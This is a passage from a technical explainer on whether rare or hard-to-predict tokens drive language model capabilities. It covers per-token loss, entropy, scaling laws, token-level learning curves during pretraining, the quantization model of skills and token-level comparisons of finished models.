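# Whether rare, hard-to-predict tokens drive the capabilities a language model learns

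## Per-token loss and what "hard to predict" can mean

A large language model is a neural network that processes text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and at each position gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During pretraining, the long first stage of training, a developer runs the model over an enormous body of text. At each position, the training procedure compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next, then adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make that token more probable. Models learn arithmetic, translation and programming this way, although the procedure doesn't explicitly target any of these skills.

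Training counts every token equally, but some tokens are much harder to predict than others. After "the United States of", nearly any model puts almost all its probability on "America". No model can reliably predict the next digit of a stranger's phone number. The last word of a proof may be easy to predict for a reader who followed the proof, while one who didn't may have to guess. One hypothesis is that a model's more impressive abilities come from a small minority of difficult tokens, and that the rest of the text contributes little. Testing it requires defining "difficult" and specifying what those few tokens are supposed to do.

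### Loss, entropy and the floor

The per-token loss, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105 nats, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.693, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.605. Each halving of the probability adds another 0.693, so one confident mistake can add more loss than dozens of good predictions combined. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) defines the aggregate loss, or cross-entropy loss, as the average of these values over a corpus. For the three probabilities above, the average is 1.80 nats, and the prediction with probability 0.01 accounts for 85% of the total.

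Some authors report loss in bits instead of nats (one bit is 0.693 nats), and some report it per character or byte instead of per token, because models split text into tokens differently. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports that the tokenizer of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, has 100,278 distinct tokens and averages 4.79 characters per token on web text. A model that assigned equal probability to every token in that vocabulary would have a loss of 11.5 nats per token.

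Entropy measures how spread out the model's prediction is, regardless of which token actually comes next. It is the sum, over all candidate tokens, of each candidate's probability times the loss the model would incur if that candidate came next. Entropy is therefore the expected loss if the model's probabilities are correct. Scheibner and colleagues compared entropy and loss in four models. In three of them, the averages agreed closely once the model had read a long stretch of text. In the fourth, Qwen3 8B, entropy was systematically lower than loss, which means the model was too confident. Even when the averages agree, entropy and loss can differ greatly at a single token, because confident predictions are sometimes wrong and uncertain ones are sometimes right.

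Part of the loss no model could remove, since writers have some freedom in how they continue, as *Know Your Limits* (2025) puts it. Suppose a writer chooses between "big" and "large" by tossing a coin. A perfect model gives each word 0.5 and loses 0.693 nats every time. A model that gives "big" 0.9 and "large" 0.1 loses 0.105 half the time and 2.303 the other half, an average of 1.204. The first 0.693 nats are irreducible loss, and the remaining 0.511 are the model's own error. The same split holds exactly for any text. In the notation of *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), the expected loss is

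L = H(Y | X) + average of KL(P ‖ Q),

where X is the preceding text, Y the next token, P the true distribution of next tokens and Q the model's. H(Y | X) is the entropy of the true distribution, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra cost of predicting with Q when P is true. It is zero only when the two match.

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how the reducible part shrinks as developers spend more. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) modelled the final loss as a function of the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

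L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

They fitted the constants to more than 400 models. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a later replication attempt, reports that these ranged from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. Doubling the model's size shrinks the middle term by a fixed factor and leaves the others unchanged. E is the loss that remains when both N and D go to infinity.

Textbook treatments such as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) identify E with the entropy of natural text. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues proposed this interpretation for language, images, video and mathematics in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), assuming that an infinitely large model with unlimited data would match the true distribution. They conceded, however, that even the largest language models of the time gave no meaningful estimate for text. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty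 in Language Models* (2026) reports a fitted floor of 0.317 nats per byte on recent text, just below the lowest loss measured there, 0.334 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, but warns that measured losses of this kind are not entropy estimates.

Whether a token is predictable also depends on how much computing power the predictor has. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of pseudorandom generators. A short program determines every digit of the output, but no efficient predictor without the secret key can do better than chance. The middle digits of the product of two long numbers are a more familiar example. The preceding text determines them completely, but a model without room to work through the multiplication can predict them little better than chance.

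So for natural text, nobody can look up a token's loss floor and subtract it. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) uses a workaround common in this literature, which is to treat a much larger model's predictions as a proxy for the true probabilities. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", the next word is nearly certain to anyone who knows Swedish geography, so a small model's uncertainty there reflects missing knowledge. After "Vänern is", many continuations are natural, and the large model is uncertain too. As Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledged, the method misclassifies tokens on which the large model is uncertain only because it lacks knowledge.

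### Four meanings of "hard"

Writers on this subject use "hard", "rare", "uncertain" and "reasoning-heavy" almost interchangeably. The four properties come apart.

A token is rare if it occurs infrequently in the corpus, but a rare token can still be easy to predict. Suppose an unusual surname has its own entry in the vocabulary. When it appears for the tenth time in a biography, after "Professor", a model can predict it very easily by copying it from a few lines earlier.

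A common word can have high loss when the model confidently predicts a different one. If a children's story opens "Once upon a bus", the model will have put nearly all its probability on "time" after "Once upon a". The entropy of that prediction is close to zero, but the loss on "bus" may be 7 nats or more, and no amount of extra computation would have made "bus" predictable.

A token can have low loss even when the model's prediction has high entropy. Entropy is often high after a full stop, since a new sentence can begin in many ways. Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 0.3 and spreads the other 0.7 evenly over a thousand other tokens. The entropy of this distribution is 5.4 nats, but if the next word is "The", the loss is only 1.2 nats.

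A token can require reasoning even if it is common and has low loss. For example, a page of close argument might end with "so the statement is", followed by "true" or "false". A model that follows the argument and gives the right word a probability of 0.95 has a loss of 0.05 nats. A model that cannot follow it and splits its probability evenly between the two words has a loss of 0.69 nats, which is still lower than many models' average loss per token. Loss therefore doesn't identify this token as hard, even though it requires more reasoning than any other on the page.

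The standard example of a token that takes reasoning to predict comes from a March 2023 conversation between Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. In Alan D. Thompson's transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), Sutskever describes a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective is about to name the culprit, and the model must predict the next word. Sutskever used the example to argue that better prediction means more understanding. Huang added that naming the murderer takes a fair amount of reasoning, and Sutskever replied that reasoning is not a well-defined concept.

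The murderer's name is not rare within the book, and the loss on it depends on the model. If there are eight suspects, a model that can identify all of them but considers each equally likely has a loss of about 2.08 nats (ln 8). A model that has worked out the answer from the clues might have a loss of 0.1 nats, but so might a model that has read a review revealing the ending and does no reasoning. Whether a token requires reasoning therefore depends on what the model already knows as well as on the text.

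| Token | Rare? | High loss? | High entropy? | Needs reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth mention of an unusual surname | Yes | No | No | No |
| "bus" after "Once upon a" | No | Yes | No | No |
| "The" opening a sentence | No | No | Yes | No |
| "false" closing an argument | No | No | No | Yes |
| Digits of a random serial number | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The murderer's name | No | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Yes, unless already known |

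Real training text contains many strings like the serial number. Finzi and colleagues cite configuration files with randomly generated access keys and hashes, which have high entropy but almost nothing to learn. Difficult mathematics is often the reverse, with low entropy and much to learn. In *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), the researcher Beren Millidge observes that good models often have lower loss on challenging mathematics and code than on random internet text, because a proof follows a structure while a blogger may go off on tangents and mention friends by name. Millidge says that much of the post is practitioner's intuition, but the mechanism is plausible, and it means that sorting tokens by loss could place reasoning-heavy text near the low-loss end.

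Loss and entropy also sort tokens differently. *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reports that a token's loss tracks the model's lack of knowledge more closely, while its entropy tracks the randomness in the text. A study that selects tokens by entropy will probably include more places where the writer had a choice of words than one that selects by loss.

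### What an average can hide

A scaling law describes the average loss, and very different changes in the loss on individual tokens can produce the same curve. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, for instance, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that the loss on single tokens tends to make its main drop at a particular learning time instead of following the smooth curve. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose we measure a model's loss on 100 tokens before and after some further training.

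| Tokens | Loss each, before | Loss each, after | Total before | Total after | Fall | Share of fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 easy | 0.10 | 0.08 | 7.0 | 5.6 | 1.4 | 7.6% |
| 20 middling | 2.5 | 1.7 | 50.0 | 34.0 | 16.0 | 87.0% |
| 10 hardest | 7.0 | 6.9 | 70.0 | 69.0 | 1.0 | 5.4% |
| All 100 | 1.27 (average) | 1.086 (average) | 127.0 | 108.6 | 18.4 | 100% |

The average loss falls by 0.184 nats. The middle 20 tokens account for 87% of that drop and the hardest 10 for about 5%, even though the hardest 10 make up 55% of the loss at the start and 64% at the end.

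The table does not show why loss on the hardest tokens barely fell. These tokens may be blocks of three random digits, in which case the model has already reached the lowest possible average loss. There are a thousand such blocks, so that minimum is ln(1000), or about 6.91. The tokens may instead depend on a difficult skill the model has not begun to learn, in which case most of the drop in loss is still to come.

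The easy tokens are not quite negligible either. Reducing their loss from 0.10 to 0.08 nats per token raises the probability of the right token from about 90.5% to 92.3%, which cuts the probability on wrong tokens by nearly a fifth. The chance of getting all 70 right in a row, with the correct text supplied each time, rises fourfold, from 0.09% to 0.37%. Long answers require long runs of tokens without an error, and for that purpose a total reduction of 1.4 nats spread over easy tokens helps as much as the same reduction anywhere else.

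### The argument that the last bits are deepest

The writer Gwern Branwen's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a response to OpenAI's release of GPT-3, did much to popularize the idea that the last small improvements in prediction matter most. Branwen describes how loss, measured in bits per character, falls in stages during training. A model that knows nothing needs 8 bits. Learning which letters are common lowers this to around 5, learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4, and learning associations between words lowers it below 3. At about 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense. After that, each further tenth of a bit takes more training and involves learning subtler things.

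In one of Branwen's examples, Janelle ate some ice cream because "he" or "she" likes sweet things. Any human reader would notice the wrong pronoun, but a model that guesses at random between the two loses only one bit, which is under 0.02 bits per character over a sentence of about seventy characters. Later errors are rarer still, such as a character who is alive and then dead ten sentences later, or ice cream that melts in a freezer. Branwen puts their contribution to the loss below a ten-thousandth of a bit. The essay estimates that people reach about 0.7 bits per character, so whatever separates a good model from a person has to be in the small remaining gap, and the last bits demand the most intelligence.

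The arithmetic is correct, as the detective story shows. In a novel of 100,000 tokens, solving the murder saves about 2 nats once, or 0.00002 nats per token, which is too little to notice in an aggregate loss. Henighan and colleagues found comparable evidence with images. When they adapted their image generators to classify pictures, accuracy kept improving with model size even after the loss on generating images had flattened out.

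But the argument shows only that a small difference in average loss can matter greatly, not that the difference comes from the hardest tokens. "She" is a common word, and a model that finds two pronouns equally likely loses 0.69 nats on it, far below the 7 nats of a random digit block. The difference in average loss is small because such tokens are few and each adds little loss. Branwen uses "last" to describe the order in which a model learns things, and does not claim that the things learned last have the highest loss. The essay places the problems where a model benefits from generalizing in the middle of the spectrum, between everyday cases that it can learn one by one and rare cases with too few instances for it to do more than memorize.

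A second gap concerns how quickly abilities improve as loss falls. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2021) accepted that loss would keep falling and that a perfect predictor of text would need most human abilities, but denied that this shows how much ability each feasible step of scaling adds. Perhaps the abilities people care about depend on a final reduction in loss too small to distinguish from sampling noise. The post's forecast that larger models would not be smarter in any way that GPT-2 was not has aged badly, but its logical point still holds. Millidge's post makes the related argument that, as models improve, getting better at predicting random web pages should add less and less skill at novel mathematics, because those pages contain so little of it.

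The human benchmark has held up worst. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 60 people made 18,530 guesses at the next token of web text. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3, and even a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant. A second experiment estimated people's loss indirectly, from bets between pairs of candidate tokens, and also found that they did worse than small models. People may have struggled with the odd way tokenizers split words, and the accuracy gap narrowed considerably when the researchers kept only whole words. Still, models that could barely reason were already better than people at the task Branwen proposed as the yardstick. More recently, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base reached 0.334 nats per byte, or about 0.48 bits, which is well under 0.7,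 though on different text. A model can evidently reach a low average loss by predicting many tokens that have little to do with thinking.

### Three claims about few tokens

"A few tokens do most of the work" can mean at least three things.

- **The loss claim:** most of the fall in aggregate loss, between two models or two points in training, happens on few tokens.
- **The training claim:** a model would learn about as much if training used only few tokens as prediction targets.
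- **The measurement claim:** losses on few tokens are enough to tell how capable a model is.

Each claim also has a stronger version in which the few tokens are the hardest ones. In the 100-token example, the loss claim holds for the 20 tokens of medium difficulty but not for the 10 hardest.

The loss claim could be true even if the training claim is false. Suppose a developer uses the table to pick the 20 tokens whose loss fell most, and trains only on those. The 70 easy tokens may stay easy through most of ordinary training partly because training keeps correcting the model's predictions of them, so the model could get worse at them once that stops. The 20 might also have improved because of training on other tokens. Predicting every "he" and "she" in a novel plausibly teaches a model to keep track of characters, which then helps it predict the murderer's name. The table shows which tokens'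 loss fell, but not which tokens the model learned from to make it fall.

The loss claim also would not establish the measurement claim. If the 20 tokens are product names and street addresses that a larger model has memorized, they explain the fall in loss but don't indicate how well the model does mathematics.

The training claim could be true even if the loss falls everywhere. In a corpus that repeats each idea in a hundred different wordings, training on a random tenth of the tokens might work as well as training on all of them, and the loss would then drop evenly across the whole corpus. The measurement claim could still be false in that case. A few general skills, learned from few targets, may combine into thousands of specific abilities that vary unpredictably between models, and then only a broad set of tests would reveal what a given model can do.

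As for the measurement claim, a forty-question exam can rank students fairly well even though none of them learned the subject from those questions. Similarly, the answer tokens of a few hundred math problems might rank language models even if no model trained on those tokens and their share of the fall in aggregate loss is too small to detect.

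## When individual tokens are learned during pretraining

To track when a model learns individual tokens, researchers save copies of it throughout training, called checkpoints, and measure each checkpoint's loss on every token in the same validation text, which the model never trains on. This gives each token a learning curve that shows when its loss fell and whether it fell all at once. Two checkpoints alone would show only how far the loss fell between them.

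### Learning curves that repeat

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained a model with 124 million parameters five times, each time with different random starting parameters and a different text order. They saved 222 checkpoints per run and tracked a million tokens. The average loss declined smoothly, but many single-token curves had sudden jumps and drops. These were not random, since a token's curve in one run was typically closer to its curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens.

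Since the five runs ordered the training text differently, a drop that recurs at the same stage can't come from a passage the model had just trained on. The mix of text was also the same at every stage. Chang and colleagues concluded that a model can learn some things only after it has learned others.

A token's frequency largely determines when the model learns it. Chang and colleagues defined a token's age of acquisition as the point where its smoothed loss curve first covers half the distance from chance to its best value. Frequency alone explained 76% of the variation in this age, and adding five other features of the text raised that only to 78%. Tokens learned late were not necessarily hard to predict, since the correlation between age of acquisition and loss at the end of training was only 0.31.

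One reason is that the measure is unreliable for tokens the model never learns. Of 122 tokens that seemed to be learned extremely early despite being very improbable given the four tokens before them, 96% were never predicted more than 5% better than chance. Their loss was lowest while the model was still learning word frequencies, and it rose afterwards. The model did forget some other tokens, and sometimes it later recovered them. In one case, the text has already mentioned a software tool called "fastlane", and the model has to predict "lane" when "fast" appears again. The loss on "lane" rose and fell similarly in all five runs.

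The models' predictions also changed in stages, first resembling plain word frequencies, then the statistics of two-token sequences, then those of three-, four- and five-token sequences. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) found the same progression in over 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and three different architectures. Word frequency, the statistics of short sequences and the similarity in meaning between a word and its context together explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' word-level predictions. So most of what a model does with ordinary words can be explained without reference to reasoning. Reasoning could still be important at a few tokens, because a few tokens out of 110,000 contribute almost nothing to the overall variation.

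### From single steps to a smooth curve

It is puzzling that the average of such irregular curves follows a scaling law. To try to explain this, Wang and colleagues did more than 110 training runs, tracking the same validation tokens as they increased one quantity at a time.

| Quantity increased | Runs | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | Main run and 2 extra | 1.5 billion | 300 billion |
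| Amount of data | 50 | 290 million | 1 to 35 billion |
| Model size | 60 | About 400 million to 6 billion | 10 billion each |

The largest model and the longest run were therefore in separate experiments. The 6-billion-parameter models were trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, which is very little by current standards.

In the curves that Wang and colleagues examined, a token's loss typically stayed on a high plateau, dropped over a short interval, and then stayed on a lower plateau. They described this with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, here running downhill:

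ℓ(a) ≈ ℓ_after + Δ · [1 − σ(λ(a − τ))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here a is the position along the axis, such as the number of training steps, τ is the learning time, Δ is the size of the drop in loss, and λ is the sharpness of the drop. The function σ rises from near 0 long before τ to near 1 long after it, so the loss falls from about ℓ_after + Δ to about ℓ_after. At τ, the loss is exactly halfway between these two values. Suppose a token's loss falls from 4 nats to 1, with τ at step 40,000 and λ equal to 2 per thousand steps. The loss is then 2.5 nats at step 40,000, and the middle 80% of the drop takes about 2,200 steps.

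Differentiating the sigmoid gives the speed at which the loss falls:

−dℓ/da ≈ Δ · λ · σ(z) · [1 − σ(z)], with z = λ(a − τ).

The product σ(z)[1 − σ(z)] reaches its maximum of 1/4 at τ and is close to zero far from τ. The speed therefore forms a single pulse centred on the learning time. In the example, the pulse peaks at 1.5 nats per thousand steps, and the area under it equals the total drop of 3 nats.

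Because the aggregate loss is an average, the speed at which it falls is the average of all the pulses. To separate when tokens drop from how they drop, Wang and colleagues slid every pulse along the axis until its centre was at zero and averaged them into one typical pulse, g. They then recorded how many tokens had each learning time, which gives a distribution p(τ). If each token's own pulse is close to g moved to that token's learning time, then

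−dL/da ≈ ∫ p(τ) · g(a − τ) dτ.

This is a convolution of p with g. It places a copy of the typical pulse at every learning time, scales each copy by the number of tokens that drop then, and adds them up. When the pulse is narrow compared with the time over which p changes, the result is a slightly blurred copy of p, multiplied by the average drop. The shape of the aggregate curve then depends almost entirely on when tokens drop.

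The measured learning times were heavy-tailed. The model learned many tokens early and fewer as training went on, but the number never fell to zero. To see why this produces a power law, suppose each doubling of training teaches the model a tenth of the tokens it has not yet learned. Out of 1,000 tokens, it learns 100 in the first doubling, 90 in the second and 81 in the third. If every token's loss drops by about the same amount when the model learns it, the loss that remains to be removed also shrinks by a tenth per doubling. A quantity that shrinks by a fixed fraction with every doubling follows a power law, here with an exponent of about 0.15. With millions of tokens, each token's drop is much too small to see in the average loss.

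If all the learning times were close together, the aggregate loss would drop abruptly, and if they were spread evenly, it would fall in a straight line. Wang and colleagues came close to testing the second case with artificial arithmetic problems, in which a model evaluated expressions of one to ten operations modulo 23. When every length was equally common, the validation loss fell almost linearly over most of training, and the model learned short expressions first and long ones last.

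On real text, the reconstruction from p and g closely matched the measured speed of the fall along all three axes. It also explained 95.5% to 98.8% of the variation in speed for 19-million-parameter models with different data mixtures and tokenizers.

Some of this agreement was bound to happen, since the average of many well-fitted curves will resemble the average of the originals. Replacing every token's own pulse with the typical one was more informative, and that worked too. However, Wang and colleagues compared pulses averaged over large groups of tokens, and such averages can look alike even when the individual tokens do not. They also said they used the sigmoid to pick out each token's main drop from noisy data, without claiming that tokens follow it exactly.

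### Which tokens come late

On average, the model learned tokens from books, papers and general web pages first, then those from mathematics and factual knowledge, then question answering and explicit reasoning, and finally code. It learned frequent tokens before infrequent ones, as in earlier work by Chang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues also measured how much preceding text the model needed to recover 90% of its full predictive performance on a token. Tokens that required more text were learned later, and this trend continued past 256 tokens of context.

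This is some of the better evidence that reasoning-heavy text is special, but the domain averages include every comma and "the" in a piece of code, so we can't tell from them whether all the tokens in code were learned slightly late or a few were learned very late. The order may also depend on how much of each kind of text was in the corpus. Wang and colleagues suggested this as one possible reason that Chinese tokens were learned slightly later than English ones, and it could also be why code was learned late.

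Loss dropped about as much in the late domains as in the others. The median drop was 0.815 across all tokens, compared with 0.806 for reasoning text, 0.803 for mathematics and 0.855 for code, and every domain's median was between 0.97 and 1.05 times the overall median. A typical reasoning token therefore contributes about as much to the fall in aggregate loss as a typical token from a web page, but later.

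The claim that the fall in loss happens on few tokens holds better between two nearby checkpoints than over the whole run, because different tokens improve at different times. In the example with 1,000 tokens, each token makes its main drop only once, and no single doubling involves more than 100 tokens, but ten doublings together involve 651. A token with high loss at step 10,000 may be easy by step 100,000, so a list of "the hard tokens" goes out of date as training continues.

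"Few tokens are moving" is true only of lasting drops, however. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, measured how much the changes on different tokens cancel out, using

D = 1 − |sum of the changes| / sum of the sizes of the changes.

D is 0 if every token's loss falls and 1 if the rises and falls balance exactly. They trained models with 14 million to 472 million parameters and compared the losses at each step with those after twice as many steps. Early in training, the aggregate loss abruptly began to fall more slowly, and around that point D rose from about 0.5 to 0.95. At 0.95, for every 100 nats of total change in token losses, 52.5 are decreases and 47.5 are increases. The average size of a token's change shrank much less than the net improvement did, from 0.75 to 0.5.

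So the losses on individual tokens change a lot even when the aggregate curve is nearly flat. Mircea and colleagues argue that this happens because adjustments that would help one set of tokens increasingly hurt another. A sigmoid fit smooths over most of these changes and keeps one main drop per token. That is reasonable for finding when a token's loss comes down for good, but it understates how much the losses fluctuate during training. Increases and decreases across tokens cancelled out less over longer intervals, which suggests that many of the changes later reverse.

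### Skills in order of use

A theory of why learning times might be heavy-tailed was already available. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that models learn in indivisible pieces, which they called quanta. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm, or a small skill such as continuing a numbered list. The model makes three assumptions:

1. Prediction depends on a set of separate skills, and at any point a network either has a given skill or lacks it.
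2. Some skills reduce the loss more than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first.
3. The frequency with which skills are needed follows a power law.

To turn these assumptions into a scaling law, number the skills from the most to the least used, and suppose that each token needs exactly one. The share of tokens that need skill k is proportional to k^(−(α+1)), where α is a positive constant. Let the average loss on a token be b if the network lacks the relevant skill and c if it has it. A network with the first n skills then loses an extra b − c on every token that needs a later one. Adding up the shares of all those tokens gives

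L(n) ≈ c + constant · (b − c) · n^(−α).

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills a network learns is proportional to its size, and the loss is a power law in model size. For training steps, Michaud and colleagues assumed that a skill needed half as often takes twice as long to learn. The number of skills learned after S steps is then proportional to S^(1/(α+1)), and the removable loss is proportional to S^(−α/(α+1)).

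The share of tokens whose skill is still missing shrinks at the same rate, so the theory predicts a heavy-tailed distribution of learning times like the one Wang and colleagues later measured. The theory also implies that a skill learned late need not be difficult, because in this model it differs from earlier skills only in being needed less often in the training text. If a developer adds more code to the corpus, coding skills are needed more often and the network should learn them sooner.

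Michaud and colleagues first checked the mechanism on an artificial task made up of 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. Each subtask required a small network to determine whether the sum of three particular bits in a string was odd or even. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the overall loss followed a smooth power law.

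The pattern was less clear in real language. They measured losses on about 10 million tokens with the Pythia models, a family of open models trained on the same text in the same order, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, excluding vocabulary embeddings. Losses close to zero were by far the most common, but most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of roughly 5 to 10 bits (3.5 to 6.9 nats). The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes.

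Michaud and colleagues borrowed terms from genetics to describe the difference. A monogenic token depends on a single skill, while a polygenic token benefits from several, each of which lowers its loss a little. They admitted that there might be a simpler explanation, in which most learning is gradual and there are no discrete skills. They also tried to find the skills directly by grouping tokens that affect the network's parameters in similar ways. The distribution of group sizes had an exponent of about −1.24, where the theory predicted −1.08. The method's uncertainty was at least 0.2, so this result is compatible with the theory but is a weak test of it.

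They also said the sharp drops might be noise, because they had only one network of each size. The repeated runs of Chang and colleagues are evidence against this, at least for changes during training. But those runs also suggest that some skills can be learned only after others, so a common skill might be learned later than a rarer one it depends on. This conflicts with the theory's assumption that skills are independent and ordered by frequency alone. Michaud and colleagues acknowledged that a network of dependencies might be more realistic.

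### A study that found no common shape

*Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR, gives a very different description of single tokens. The researchers trained the open model OLMo-2 on several amounts of data and recorded the validation loss for each token. The loss curves were varied and often noisy, with no obvious shared form. A power law, one of the explanations that Wang and colleagues had rejected, fitted a substantial fraction of tokens well. The familiar scaling law for the whole corpus appeared only when losses were averaged over enough tokens.

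Both studies attribute the smoothness of the aggregate curve to averaging. They differ on what goes into the average, and there are at least three possible explanations for that difference.

The first is that they fitted different curves. Wang and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to every token, which yields a learning time even for a token without a sharp transition, because a wide sigmoid can fit a gradual decline. The OLMo-2 study fitted power laws, which can also fit a noisy step reasonably well. Plotted against training steps, a power law is steep at first and then almost flat, much like the curve for a token that drops early. When the measurements are noisy or few, a good fit with one curve is weak evidence against the other.

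The studies also summarized their tokens differently. Wang and colleagues argued against power laws for single tokens from representative curves, and the larger collection they displayed consisted of high-signal examples, which are the ones most likely to look clean. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) shows how much this can matter. Its authors used strict criteria to pick out tokens whose loss had clearly stagnated, risen or fallen. The tokens that met none of the criteria had no trend that held across model sizes. (Rho-1, a 2024 project on data selection, also sorted tokens into groups, four of them, by whether their loss began and ended high or low.)

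The third explanation is that many tokens depend on more than one skill. Suppose the next word in a chemistry textbook becomes a little more predictable when the model learns the style of textbooks, again when it learns the names of common compounds, and again when it can balance an equation. The loss on that word falls in several small steps, which could easily look like a smooth decline if measured only a few times. To explain why learning times are heavy-tailed, Wang and colleagues instead assumed that a token becomes easy only once the model has learned the last of the regularities it needs, which produces a single late drop. The right assumption probably varies from token to token. The answer to a multiplication problem is close to all-or-nothing, while many kinds of partial knowledge help predict the next word of an essay.

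This third explanation seems the most likely to account for a real difference, since Michaud and colleagues had already seen most of their tokens improve at several model sizes. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) found evidence that sudden changes also occur. They split changes in loss along different directions in a model's parameter space and grouped examples whose losses changed together. They found breakthroughs that the aggregate curve had hidden, in both artificial arithmetic and English text. If a token is involved in several breakthroughs, its loss curve can look gradual even though each change was abrupt.

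A direct test would fit both kinds of curve to the same tokens and see which better predicts the loss at checkpoints left out of the fit. Wang and colleagues have released a million token curves, so anyone could run this test. Until someone does, the evidence is stronger for the heavy-tailed spread of learning than for the claim that each token is learned in one step. If a large share of tokens improve gradually, more tokens are improving at any one moment than the stepwise account implies.

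### Changing the order of learning

Wang and colleagues also tried to use learning times to speed up training. They trained a reference model with 290 million parameters, estimated learning times for a billion tokens of candidate training text, and scored each sample by the fraction of its tokens that the model had learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They then resumed training from step 2,000 with more of the highest-scoring samples and fewer of the lowest-scoring ones. The validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mixture.

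A second version updated the mixture during training. After the first 1,000 training steps, it favoured the samples whose loss was predicted to fall most at that stage, and its speedup settled at about 1.12 times over a run of 5 billion tokens. Wang and colleagues made the predictions by fitting a power law to the loss on each sample, so the method works without assuming stepwise learning. This doesn't contradict their account, because a sample averages over many tokens, but it means the speedup isn't evidence for stepwise learning in particular.

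Both versions reweighted whole samples. Wang and colleagues considered it impractical to adjust the data token by token, because a model has to process everything before a token to predict it. Each favoured sample therefore still trained the model to predict many tokens that it had already learned or could not yet learn. The experiment shows that some samples are more useful than others at a given stage, but not that a model could learn as much from a small set of target tokens, which the training claim requires.

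The effects were much larger on the artificial arithmetic problems, where each example has a single answer token and the loss counts only that token. Wang and colleagues resumed training at steps 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000, each time moving ten percentage points of the mixture from problems the model had learned early to ones it was about to learn. The model reached a target loss 2.32, 3.42 and 5.58 times as fast. More of the drops in loss happened sooner, but individual drops were no larger. The most useful problems were always near the model's current stage, and were harder later in training.

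This makes it unlikely that the hardest examples are always the best ones to train on. Wang and colleagues also trained for another 10,000 steps with wrong answers to some problems, affecting 5% of the data. When these were problems that the reference model had never learned, the validation loss was almost the same as with correct answers, so at that stage the hardest problems were no more useful than noise. When they were problems that the model had learned early, it forgot some of what it knew and its loss rose, although it then improved at about the same rate as before. This shows that what a model has already learned can still be damaged, but it doesn't prove that a model needs to keep practising easy problems, because wrong answers are worse than missing ones.

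Learning times from one run roughly predicted those in another. The order of learning had a correlation of 0.87 between two runs with different mixtures of easy and hard arithmetic problems. Agreement was worst for the problems learned last, which matter most to anyone looking for a small set of difficult, valuable examples.

### Lower loss and greater ability

All of these studies track loss, and the 11% speedup is in reducing validation loss, not in learning to write working programs or solve mathematical problems. Loss and these abilities may improve together, but this can't be inferred from the token curves. A model's abilities can change while its loss on a token stays flat. Chang and colleagues pointed out that a model can have the same loss on a token at two points in training but predict it in different ways, for example from word frequencies at first and by reasoning later.

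Code has the latest learning times, but a late-learned token in a program could be either the correct condition in a loop or an arbitrary variable name. The loss on both could drop by the same amount at the same step, though only learning the condition would help the model write a program that works.

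## Which tokens improve when models get better

Researchers can compare the losses of a better and a worse finished model on the same text, instead of following one model through training. The better model may differ in its random seed, tokenizer or size, and which tokens improve may depend on which of these differs. The published results seem contradictory, with gains on difficult tokens that depend on context in one comparison and on the most common English words in another.

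### Smaller starting weights

A network's weights (the parameters that multiply its inputs) start as random numbers. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (Hang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether smaller random numbers work better. Each weight was drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation d^(−γ), where d is the number of inputs to the layer. The usual choice is γ = 0.5. For a layer with 2,048 inputs, γ = 1 makes the initial weights about 45 times smaller.

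At first, the advantage nearly vanished in larger models. Smaller weights lowered the validation loss by about 0.05 in a model with 0.1 billion parameters, but by only 0.003 in one with 1.5 billion. Hang and colleagues traced this to two standard network components that masked the effect, and adjusting them restored the advantage.

They then compared the two kinds of model on 4 billion validation tokens. For each token they computed a symmetric probability gap,

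G = 2(p_small − p_standard) / (p_small + p_standard),

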